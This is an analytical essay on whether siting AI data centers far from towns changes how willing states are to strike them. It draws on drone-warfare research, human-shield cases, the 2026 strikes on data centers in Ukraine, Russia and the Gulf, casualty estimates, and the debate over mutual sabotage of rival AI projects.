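Leaders and officials seem to share the public's preference for drones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. A handbook chapter, *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, concludes that drones make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants because no pilot is at risk.

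Not every state that has armed drones uses them. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive*, count eighteen countries that possess them. The political scientist Amy Zegart had earlier counted nine that had used them in combat, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. States that expect to fight are more likely to buy armed drones, so a strong link between owning them and using force would not show that the drones caused states to use force.

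Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports 421 drone strikes in 2018 and 4,957 in 2023, by governments and armed groups together. Deaths rose much more slowly, by 168% to a little over 3,000, so the average strike killed about 2.7 people in 2018 and 0.6 in 2023. These figures are consistent with less deadly force leading to more frequent use, but also with small drones replacing mortars and artillery in wars that were happening anyway.

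### When the target is empty

Most research on drones is about risk to the attacker. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has also studied attacks on targets with nobody aboard, which are closer to remote siting. In his survey of military officers, a Shahed 129 drone was five times as likely to be their choice for a shootdown as a Su-25 with a crew, although both posed the same threat, according to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO's review of his book *The Remote Revolution*.

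This large effect can't come from respect for civilians, because the crew of a Su-25 are soldiers. The officers may have been reluctant to kill anyone, or they may have feared how the other side would respond to a dead crew. In the rule, λ represents the reluctance and r represents the fear. The distinction hardly matters for siting, since both kinds of restraint weaken when fewer people are inside the target.

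Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the idea that a state responds differently to a shootdown when the crew dies. He put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

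None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They suggested protests at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights, or routes further from the border. All three teams whose crews died proposed strikes, and two of them also talked about punishing Katunia. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose crews died is one in 35. That is good evidence for such a small study. But planners in a short game don't answer to voters, whereas a real president might.

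Two incidents in 2015 fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In PRIO's summary, Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones produce "more but milder conflicts". Leaders use force more often because it risks less, and each use is less likely to grow into a war. He told MIT News that people had expected drones to be a "slippery slope" to escalation, but that in many cases escalation doesn't happen (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). The PRIO reviewer objects that he studied incidents one at a time but gives much broader policy advice. A state that ignores the loss of one drone may still respond after losing several.

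The same pattern might hold for a nearly empty data center. If a strike killed nobody, the victim's government would have no deaths to answer for, so the attacker could expect a weaker response and would be more willing to strike. However, a Predator costs about $4 million and a large AI data center costs billions. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders don't care enough about losing a drone to risk a war over it, but he accepts that they might if their losses seriously weakened their military. A government that had staked its security on one AI project would feel the loss of its data center even if nobody died.

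### Civilians placed beside a target

If states are less restrained when fewer people are at risk, putting more people at risk should deter attacks. Armed forces have often acted on this belief by placing civilians or prisoners next to things they want to protect. The laws of war forbid using human shields, but shields don't make a military target immune, and the attacker can try to blame the enemy for putting them there.

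According to the GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, human shields deter attacks more effectively when more civilians are likely to die, and the attacker can expect more blame for going ahead. *The paradox of using human shields in war*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, argues that shields work only for fairly minor targets, such as an arms depot or a single militant. An attacker who can't hit one depot without killing many civilians is better off looking for another. In the rule's terms, a minor target has a low break-even number, D*, which a crowd can easily exceed.

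In November 2006, Israel telephoned Mohammed Baroud, one of many militant commanders in Gaza, to say it was about to bomb his house. Hundreds of people gathered in and around the house, and Israel called off the strike.

Human shields have also worked against a larger campaign. In May 1995 NATO bombed Bosnian Serb ammunition depots. Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred UN personnel and chained some of the observers to military targets, as a paper from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, mentions. NATO stopped bombing. It resumed at the end of August, once the UN had moved its people out of reach, and continued for more than two weeks. This is the clearest case of its kind because the bombing stopped and restarted as the risk to these people changed. But the massacre at Srebrenica in July and the shelling of a Sarajevo market in August had also made NATO more determined.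 And the hostages were peacekeepers sent by NATO members and partners, whose governments had more reason to protect them than to protect foreign civilians.

Iraq's use of human shields looks far less successful. From late August to early December 1990, after invading Kuwait, it held hundreds of Western and Japanese civilians at strategic sites. In *Human Shields and the Gulf War*, de la Paz (2023) uses newly available records to show that coalition leaders were prepared for some hostages to die and for the political damage that would follow. They couldn't avoid every shielded site because some were too important and they often didn't know where the hostages were. Instead, they planned extra precautions and a rescue operation in Kuwait City, which would have put their own troops at more risk.

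Saddam Hussein released the hostages in December under diplomatic pressure, de la Paz writes, so nobody knows whether the leaders would have gone through with the attack. The plans are still striking because the hostages were citizens of the attacking countries, whom leaders surely valued more than Iraqi bystanders. The coalition changed how it meant to attack because of them, but it still planned to attack. The following January, Iraq announced that it would use captured airmen as human shields. President George H. W. Bush vowed not to relax the offensive in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POWs to Be Shields, Iraq Says* (1991).

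De la Paz suggests that American officials may also have gone ahead because they believed that being deterred would encourage others to shield targets with civilians. Discouraging this would add to the benefit of a strike (B), beyond the value of hitting the target itself. A rival could reason the same way about a data center in a city if it suspected that the owner had put it there for protection.

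Islamic State also tried to hide among civilians. In 2016 it moved arms depots into the most crowded parts of Raqqa and held meetings in hospitals and mosques, according to another IRSEM paper. The American-led coalition still bombed the city heavily in 2017.

### Who gets the blame

An attacker that can blame the enemy for the civilians' presence faces a smaller penalty for their deaths. In the rule, both r and λ may fall for people the attacker calls shields. So the same number of people at risk may restrain an attacker less at one site than at another.

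Commentators disagree about who deserves the blame. An article in Lawfare argues that international institutions have ignored Hamas's use of civilians as shields in Gaza, and so have rewarded a tactic that will kill more civilians in later wars. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that Gaza has very few places away from civilians, that shielding requires intent, and that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International found no evidence of it when they investigated earlier wars there. It adds that an enemy's crime would not remove Israel's own duty to protect civilians. Intent also matters for data centers. Companies build them near cities for reasons such as fast connections to customers and access to staff, which is not shielding, though an attacker could still call it that.

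Surveys suggest that most Americans will accept many bystanders' deaths if the target is valuable enough. Sagan and Valentino described a meeting of 20 Taliban leaders in a building with 40 civilians who didn't know about it. *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that 66% approved of killing everyone in the building rather than letting the leaders escape. Approval depended partly on the civilians' nationality. People may be even more willing to approve a strike when they can't tell who the bystanders are, as the experiments in *What I don’t know can hurt you* showed, though the Britons in them were less willing to bomb than the Americans.

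The cases suggest that nearby civilians protect a target better when the attacker doesn't need to destroy it. If a state believed that the AI in a data center could decide which country survives, it might bomb the data center, and D* for that target would be very high. Nearby civilians would be much better protection for an ordinary commercial data center that the attacker only wanted to damage to send a message.

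### Warnings and the time of day

Attackers can time a strike for when fewer people are at the target. Israel chose a Sunday in June 1981 to bomb Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, just outside Baghdad. Its government explained the next day that it had expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts who worked there to be away on the Christian day of rest. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

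The Israeli government also said that it had attacked before the reactor started up because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. If this was sincere, Israel attacked sooner out of concern for the city's people, since it expected a later strike to put many more of them at risk. A company that planned to power its data center with an on-site reactor would give a rival a similar reason to attack before the reactor started up.

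Attacking a building at night doesn't always mean it will be empty. NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade soon after 2 am on 23 April 1999 and killed 16 employees on the night shift. The station was back on the air within hours. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal noted that the authorities might have expected the attack and so bore some of the responsibility. A Serbian court later sent the station's director to prison for failing to evacuate the staff. An attack on a data center, which also has to run all night, would be a close parallel. It would probably also leave the two sides arguing over whether anyone had given a proper warning.

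At night, people also leave offices and shops for home. A night strike on the data center would spare most of its staff, but in a suburb it would endanger neighbours asleep at home, a risk that would be absent in a desert.

A warning can protect civilians better than striking at night, especially when the target is a building. Armies often don't warn before strikes on people, because a militant who gets a phone call will leave with his neighbours, but a reactor or data center stays where it is. In June 2025 the Israeli military warned people online to leave the area around Iran's Arak reactor and bombed the reactor hours later. Iranian state media said the site had already been evacuated.

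Warnings change the arithmetic of siting. In the earlier hypothetical case, moving a target cuts expected deaths from 500 to 20. Suppose the attacker can give a warning that gets nine out of ten people out of the way at either site. Expected deaths are then 50 in the suburb and 2 in the desert, and the move changes the attacker's decision only if

2 < D* ≤ 50

instead of 20 < D* ≤ 500. An attacker with a break-even number of 200 would have left the suburban site alone without a warning, but it can now warn the residents and strike. The suburb protects the data center only against attackers who would refuse to kill even 50 people, or who can't or won't warn anyone. A warning does have a price, because the defender can ready its air defences and copy its most valuable files to another site, which lowers p or B and therefore D*.

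A warning is unlikely to work equally well in both places, though. Thirty technicians in a desert could drive away in ten minutes, but in a city the warning would have to reach thousands of people, many of them asleep or ill, and some might go to the building to protect it, as the crowd did at Baroud's house.

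## Who would die in a strike on an AI data center

No known attack has hit a data center that was training one of the world's most advanced AI models. In 2026, though, several countries bombed more ordinary data centers, including a few that did AI work, and the reports give some idea of who gets hurt. NBC News had counted at least 27 attacks by 17 October, a figure that CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) describes as conservative. (CEOBS, the Conflict and Environment Observatory, is a British nonprofit that studies the pollution wars cause.)

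The Russian state agency Sputnik counted six strikes on five Ukrainian data centers in October, based on the Russian defence ministry's claims (*Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers*, 2026). Russian drones hit another data center in Dnipro on the night of 1–2 December, according to the Russian technology site CNews (*Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ*, 2026).

### Where the attacks happened and why

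Iran hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. It also damaged one in Bahrain, though the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* says it is unclear whether Iran meant to. In July it fired missiles at the Bahrain site. 聯合新聞網's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, a Taiwanese article drawing on CNN, reports that Iran called data centers legitimate targets early in the war and that its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region. The Iranian agency Mehr News defended the strikes in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, saying the sites supported American military operations.

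Iran's own data centers also came under attack. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a strike on 11 March hit one in Tehran that was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data. There seem to be no recorded deaths at any of these sites.

A Russian missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's backup data center in Kyiv in February 2022, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language chronology. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers systematically in September 2026. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry said it was hitting places that handled intelligence for Ukraine's military. A day later the ministry published a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", which suggests that cutting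 off ordinary Ukrainians was at least part of the purpose.

Several of the Kyiv data centers were inside office buildings, and one was in a congress and exhibition center. Employees of other companies worked nearby, sometimes in the same building.

In October, Ukraine retaliated by striking three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The Armenian article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (mitk.am, 2026) says the aim was to disrupt military planning and communications. A senior official told its reporter that Ukrainians also wanted to show the Russians that both sides could carry out such strikes. The Kaluga site is in an industrial park. Fire Point, which made the drones, said the site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck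 Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

A week later, Ukrainian drones hit a large data center that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building in the Saratov region. A senior manager said the attack hadn't affected operations, which is plausible because the center was unfinished.

| Attack in 2026 | Setting | Reason given | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March | Commercial cloud sites | Support for American forces | None known |
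| Datagroup, Kyiv, 25 September | Business centre in the city | Use by Ukrainian military intelligence | 4 dead, 7 injured |
| Kyiv, 27 September | Mobile operator's data center | Internet for Ukrainian forces | 3 injured |
| Yandex, October | Kaluga site in an industrial park | Military use, and retaliation | No deaths known |
| Sberbank, October | Under construction | Part of the same campaign | No deaths known |
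| Dnipro, December | City | Processing intelligence and satellite images | None known |

### The four people who died in Kyiv

The deadliest of these attacks seems to be the one on the afternoon of Friday 25 September. A drone hit a business centre where the internet provider Datagroup had a data center. Mediasat's *Russian drone hits Kyiv data center building home to internet provider Datagroup* (2026) lists an IT company and the national computer sports federation among the other tenants. The building was 300 metres from a metro entrance, and cars caught fire in a car park nearby. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the toll at four dead and seven injured, one of them a child, in a post that Antena 3's *Rusia a început să atace centrele de date și furnizorii de internet* reproduces.

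*Russia continues attacking data centres* reports that Datagroup said none of its employees were hurt and sent its condolences to the families of the dead. Unless the company was mistaken, the dead were people who happened to be near the data center.

The same thing happened at other sites in Kyiv. When Russia destroyed the center used by MiroHost, a web hosting company, two days earlier, the staff were in a shelter elsewhere, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a translated Scientific American article. Cosmonova said its employees were safe after two strikes put its data center out of business. On 27 September two strikes hit a data center in the capital. The first injured three people, including two children who were unlikely to be staff, according to Mint's *Russia Strikes Kill Four in Ukraine, Damage Kyiv Data Center*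 (2026).

A surprise attack on an American or Chinese data center would probably catch a larger share of the staff inside than a strike in Kyiv would. People in Kyiv have had more than four years of air-raid alerts and know where to go, whereas technicians in Texas have no siren and most likely no shelter.

If the four deaths were the only ones in the 27 attacks NBC reported, the average was about 0.15 per attack. That figure is uncertain because both governments have reasons to hide what happened at a damaged site, and some cases are unclear. On 28 September a drone hit an office building in Dnipro, and officials reported casualties but didn't say which companies were inside. The same day, a drone strike on a National Academy of Sciences building near a telecoms office in Kyiv killed one person and injured three. Meduza doesn't identify the intended target.

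The average is also low because the attacks were small. Most seem to have involved a few drones aimed at a building or part of one. A state trying to stop a rival's most important AI project would presumably use much more force and kill more people.

### Lost payments, phones and warnings

The attacks disrupted the lives of far more people than they injured. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet trouble after the strikes of 23 September. Three television channels stopped broadcasting, and RTVI reports faults in the state procurement system and at banks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the Yandex strikes in Russia interfered with email, payments and navigation, and mitk.am reports that they also affected food delivery and taxi apps. In the Gulf, people had trouble with bank payments and booking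 rides.

These effects reached people far from the strikes. In Lutsk, some 400 kilometres from Kyiv by road, the electronic boards at bus stops went dark, and the city council blamed the damage to data centers in the capital. A missile that hit an internet traffic exchange in Kyiv cut off one provider's customers in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions.

In September Amazon concluded that it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only at two of its damaged Gulf sites. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or copies in other regions.

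If a fire at a data center delays an air-raid alert, someone could die at home in a strike on a different target. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia was attacking the flow of "life-saving information", Tom's Hardware reports. No death from an alert delayed in this way seems to be on record, and one would be very hard to prove, since many people ignore alerts that do arrive.

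The evidence on medical care is thin. A Ukrainian military blogger, Данильченко, claims in *Война "дата-центров"* that doctors could no longer write electronic prescriptions and that pharmacies stopped dispensing insulin until paper prescriptions came back. He gives no source, and no health authority or hospital appears to have confirmed it. If the claim is true, it comes closest so far to showing how a strike on a data center could kill patients. Mehr News reports that Kirk Cameron, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Time that losing key data centers could harm health care, emergency services and power grids, but he didn't point to patients who had died.

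How badly people suffer seems to depend mostly on whether the operator kept copies elsewhere. MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and only about one in 20 of its customers had problems after it lost its Kyiv site. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Another Kyiv center, Parkovyi, closed permanently on 1 October but had already set up its customers' data in the European Union, according to 24 Канал's *Россия нанесла удар по еще одному дата-центру в Киеве*. Yandex evidently had less backup capacity.

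*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that states must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control against the effects of attacks. Building data centers far from homes would be one such precaution against blast and fire. Distance would not keep a hospital from losing records held on the servers, and the precaution against that is a copy stored elsewhere.

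### Smoke and spilled fuel

A burning data center also pollutes its surroundings. It holds diesel for backup generators, large batteries, miles of plastic-coated cable and chemicals for cooling and fighting fires. The CEOBS analysis, which HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고* summarises, lists what these can release:

- fuel and lubricating oil, which can get into soil and water;
- soot containing polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, some of which cause cancer;
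- toxic gases and metals such as nickel, cobalt and lead from batteries;
- dioxins from burning PVC and flame-retardant plastics;
- hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas, from some fire-suppression chemicals.

CEOBS says that data centers are often close to where people live, but that there is too little baseline data to work out how much harm strikes on them do. Nobody seems to have measured the air or water around any of the sites hit in 2026, or counted illnesses there.

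AI campuses could be worse in this respect because they are larger. A new building on the edge of Newport in Wales has 60 backup diesel generators. Colossus 2, an AI campus owned by Elon Musk's xAI, is to run partly on 41 gas turbines, according to National Herald's *Here's why hidden costs of AI boom fuel data centre backlash*.

Remote siting would reduce the harm from smoke, since smoke thins out with distance and fewer people would breathe it. It would do less to reduce the harm from contaminated water, because fuel that reaches a river or an aquifer can travel to people who live far from the fire. Firefighters would be exposed to the smoke wherever the site was.

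### Who works and lives at large AI sites

Companies publish job numbers to win over local politicians, so the figures for large campuses are public but probably too high. Microsoft has said that its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would need more than 3,000 construction workers at the peak and that the first data center there would employ about 500 people. When Meta announced a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, the state expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. According to National Herald, which cites the BBC, a Brookings report found that data centers create fewer local jobs than the industry claims.

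A large campus has roughly six to ten times as many people on site during construction as after it is finished. Companies open the first halls while still building the others, so technicians and builders work there together for several years.

The number of people living nearby varies widely. Mount Pleasant has roughly 800 residents per square mile and Richland Parish about 36. Kyiv had around 9,000 before the full-scale invasion. These averages can mislead because they don't show who lives right next to a site. In Newport, 27 houses border a 46-acre data center campus, according to Formosa Deportiva's *The datacentre next door*, a repost of a British article. A 23-metre-high hall looms over the garden of one resident, Dale Johnston. The Straits Times' *European opposition mounts to AI data centre boom* reports that campaigners in Naas, a town southwest of Dublin, say land where Microsoft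 wants to build comes within 130 metres of family homes.

The size of the largest campuses partly protects people living nearby. The original plan for Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, covered ten square miles. If the site were square, a hall in the middle would be more than a mile and a half from the nearest boundary, and a strike on it would endanger few neighbours even if a city began at the fence.

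In the United States, developers plan to put 67% of new data centers in rural areas because energy is cheaper there, according to the Modern War Institute. Many AI data centers will therefore be far from cities, even if no one considered the risk of war when choosing the sites.

### A city site and a remote one

These figures allow a rough estimate of direct deaths. It is much cruder than the military's method for predicting casualties, and the aim is to see what moves the total. Write

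expected deaths = wW + nN

where W is the number of people on the site, N is the number of neighbours in danger, and w and n are the shares of each group that the attack kills.

The number of people on site, W, depends on the hour. If 500 staff each work 40 hours a week, they work 20,000 hours in total, which is roughly enough for 250 people on site during weekday working hours and 60 at other times. A similar calculation for 5,000 builders working 50-hour weeks gives about 4,000 on site by day and 400 at night.

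To calculate N, we assume that the attack endangers people in a tenth of a square mile around the site. That area would have 900 residents at night at Kyiv's population density, 80 at Mount Pleasant's, and 4 at Richland Parish's. We assume that a little under half of them are at home during the day.

The bombing of Serbian state television gives a starting point for w. Amnesty International reported that at least 120 people were working in the building that night, and 16 died, so at most about 13% of them were killed. The estimate uses 10%. For neighbours it uses 2%, a guess based on their being further from the target.

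| Site | Running, day | Running, night | Peak construction, day | Peak construction, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, as dense as Kyiv | 33 | 24 | 408 | 58 |
| Suburb, as dense as Mount Pleasant | 26 | 8 | 401 | 42 |
| Countryside, as thinly settled as Richland Parish | 25 | 6 | 400 | 40 |

Moving the running data center from the city to the countryside reduces the expected deaths of neighbours from 18 to almost none at night and from 8 to almost none by day. The expected deaths of workers don't change, so the move prevents three quarters of all expected deaths at night but only a quarter by day.

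During peak construction, a daytime strike would kill almost as many people in the desert as in the city, because construction workers would account for 400 of the 408 expected deaths in the city. The figure of 400 is probably too high, since the workers are spread over a huge site. If only a tenth of them were near the attack, 40 workers would die by day and 4 at night. Even then, a daytime strike on an unfinished campus in the desert would kill more people than a night-time strike on a finished one in the city.

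An unfinished campus might seem an unlikely target because it can't train anything yet, but the Sberbank site was one.

A remote site can also put more people near the target. A campus far from any town may need to house its builders, and the easiest place is a camp beside the site. If 3,000 builders slept there and faced the same 2% risk as neighbours, a night strike would be expected to kill 60 of them, as well as 40 people at work. That total of 100 is higher than the 58 at the city site, where the builders had gone home to other parts of town. The company could avoid this by housing the builders a few miles away and busing them in.

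The results depend most on n, the share of neighbours killed. If a heavy or badly aimed attack killed 10% of the neighbours, 96 people would die at the city site at night and still about 6 in the countryside. If the attack were as limited as most of the strikes of 2026, n might be 0.2% and the city toll about 8, close to the countryside's 6, though w would probably be lower as well.

Fewer staff would further lower the expected deaths at the remote site. If Brookings is right and a finished site employs 100 people instead of 500, with the same shifts, about a dozen would be at work at night, and a strike then would be expected to kill one of them. Expected deaths at the city site would fall only to 19.

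In an office district, a strike would kill more people by day than at night. The Kyiv business centre was full on a Friday afternoon and would have been nearly empty at midnight. If 2,000 people worked in the buildings next to a data center, a daytime strike would add 40 deaths and a night strike almost none.

These figures leave out the wounded. The Belgrade strike injured about as many people as it killed, and the Kyiv strike injured seven and killed four. At those rates, the 6 deaths at the remote site at night would mean 12 to 17 people killed or wounded. Nearly all of them would be technicians, guards and cleaners, who are civilians even if the attacker regards the building as a military target.

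### Sites that only train models

Indirect deaths depend on what the data center does. The public doesn't use a model while a company is training it, so destroying a site used only for training interrupts a project without disrupting services such as card payments. Nearly all the deaths then come from the strike itself and the pollution it causes, and both kinds are fewer when the site is remote.

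Other data centers run chatbots, store hospital records or run banking systems. Their users can be anywhere, and a strike cuts off their service whether the building is in a city or a desert. The data centers that Ukraine hit held Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on Nvidia chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, two of the Yandex sites did both AI work and everyday cloud computing.

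Deaths from disrupted services could matter more than the direct deaths in the table above. Suppose a strike disrupts services for ten million people for three days in a country where nine people in a thousand die each year, or about one in 40,000 each day. About 750 of the ten million would have died in that time anyway. If missed prescriptions or slower ambulances raised the death rate by 1%, there would be 7 or 8 more deaths, slightly more than the 6 direct deaths at the remote site at night.

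A rise that small would be undetectable in the statistics. The 1% increase is a guess, and for most kinds of outage the true figure may be close to zero. But a tiny effect on a large population would be enough to outweigh the direct deaths at a remote site, and moving the data center wouldn't reduce that effect.

Losing a chatbot for three days would probably kill very few people today. That could change if hospitals and emergency services come to depend on AI models that run in a few very large data centers. Operators can reduce the danger by running the same model in several places, as MiroHost did with its customers' websites.

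It may also be hard to tell which sites only train models. Much the same chips can train a model and then serve it to the public, so a company can switch a campus from one use to the other, or split it between them, with no change visible from outside. An attacker who expected only to interrupt a training run might also cut off a service used by millions of people.

The harm to civilians would also depend on how the data center gets its electricity. If a training site has its own power plant, as Colossus 2 partly does, destroying that plant might not cut off anyone else's power. If the site shares a plant or substation with nearby towns, they could lose power too. In a sparsely populated area, few people would be affected, but they might have only one hospital and no second line to supply it.

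## How much restraint remains when AI data centers are remote

Suppose an attacker expects a strike on an AI campus to kill 200 civilians if the campus is beside a town and 5 if it is remote. Both numbers are invented, though 5 is close to the rough estimate of 6 for a night strike on a finished rural site. Whether the remote location makes an attack more likely depends on the attacker.

### Three attackers

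Set the casualty weight, λ, at 1, so that the attacker measures every cost and benefit in expected civilian deaths. The break-even number is then

D* = pB − C − R

Each attacker in the table has a 50% chance of success (p) and an operating cost (C) of 50.

| Attacker | Benefit (B) | Retaliation and political reaction (R) | D* | Beside the town (200 deaths) | Remote (5 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
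| Hesitant | 400 | 100 | 50 | Holds off | Strikes |
| Determined | 2,300 | 100 | 1,000 | Strikes | Strikes |
| Deterred | 400 | 400 | −250 | Holds off | Holds off |

Moving the data center to a remote site saves 195 lives if the attacker is determined and leads to five more deaths if the attacker is hesitant. The hesitant and deterred attackers value the target equally, but the deterred one holds back from the remote site only because it fears a heavier response.

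Hesitant attackers are a fairly special case, because with the same p, C and R, siting changes the decision only if B is between about 310 and 700. Their restraint is also fragile. If a shock cuts λ from 1 to 0.2, the hesitant attacker's D* rises from 50 to 250, and it will bomb the campus beside the town as well. The deterred attacker won't strike whatever happens to λ, because the strike isn't worth it even if nobody dies.

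### Which attacker a real state resembles

A rival that fears losing a race to superintelligence might strike to ensure its own survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the possibility that other governments would risk nuclear war to protect themselves if they feared that the United States would use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. A leader that determined would be unlikely to call off a strike because it could kill 200 people in a nearby town.

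The attacker first has to believe in the danger, though. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose these are independent and the determined attacker's B of 2,300 applies only if all three are true. If the attacker gives each a 50% chance, B shrinks to an eighth and D* falls to about −6, so it strikes nowhere. At 60% each, D* is about 98 and the town protects the campus. At 70%, D* is about 244 and the town no longer does. A rival that grows more alarmed could therefore go from deterred to determined with only a short hesitant stage in between.

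Researchers disagree about how alarmed governments will become. According to Patell and Guest, estimates of the chance of preventive war vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, describes the variables that create pressure for such an attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sums up the study's conclusion on whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

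Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. The combined 42% includes cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, which he considers much more likely than missiles, so the chance of a physical strike is well below 42% on his figures. He thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, since it can't compete in AI any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models.

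A state already at war is more likely to be determined, because its enemy is already retaliating and one more strike adds less to R than it would in peacetime. Delaney says that if fighting had broken out over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

The attacks of 2026 are a poor guide to peacetime. Iran hit Amazon's sites after the United States and Israel had attacked its armed forces and leaders, so it could punish American companies and threaten their Gulf customers at little extra risk to itself. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute.

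The attacks in Kyiv show that being in a city gave data centers little protection from Russia. But most of them involved a few drones and killed nobody, so they show only that Russia's D* was above a handful of deaths. Russia might still have refused to kill 200 people. Nobody has published a list of the data centers that Russia or Ukraine considered attacking but spared. Retaliation also mattered even during the war, since Ukraine answered the Kyiv strikes by hitting Yandex.

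The hesitant attacker most resembles a state considering a limited strike in peacetime, perhaps to delay a project by a few months or to send a warning. B is modest, and a cyberattack might achieve most of it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is already part of a cyber command's job. If the target is on American or Chinese soil, fear of retaliation probably makes D* negative for a missile strike. The Modern War Institute similarly says that placing data centers inside large countries protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

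Covert sabotage is a more plausible peacetime case. Delaney's examples include secretly hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage a grid connection or blow up a data center. The Modern War Institute expects Russia to find ways to threaten data centers in northern Europe, where Finland's building boom has reached Lapland. If a fire at an isolated data center killed nobody, the host government could treat it as a crime or an accident. But the public would demand to know who was responsible for a fire that killed a family living next to a data center, and a saboteur who expected that might hold off.

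### The dispute over MAIM and what it means for siting

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states will threaten one another's AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that rules for sabotage make the race less volatile. On that view, most attackers are determined, and moving data centers away from towns simply saves lives.

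The main critics doubt that states would strike at all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may never find the right moment to attack. An attack might not work, since the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere, and it could start a war. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as unacceptable.

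In the rule, these objections lower p and B and raise R, which pushes D* below zero. If Wildeford and Delaney are right about physical strikes, remote siting removes no restraint, because fear and doubt already provide all of it. Remote siting also saves few lives, since there would be few strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the norms will change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect that governments which grasp the danger will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's project. If they are right, R will fall over the coming years and the D* of a deterred rival will climb through the range between 5 and 200. While it is in that range, a town beside the campus could prevent a strike. How long that lasts would depend on how quickly opinion changed.

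*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, questions what sabotage can achieve. Developers who notice tampering can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and AI progress slowed but never stopped, even after physical strikes. He admits the sample is small.

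A strike that only delays a project is worth less to the attacker, so D* falls. But MIRI also argues that a threat strong enough to stop a determined country would probably have to include targets outside the AI industry, many of which are in cities. The essay favors drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in data centers. The leading chip factories are near large Taiwanese cities. Remote siting protects civilians only if the data center itself is the target. It would not protect them in Delaney's most extreme case, in which China explodes nuclear weapons high above the United States and destroys electronics across the continent.

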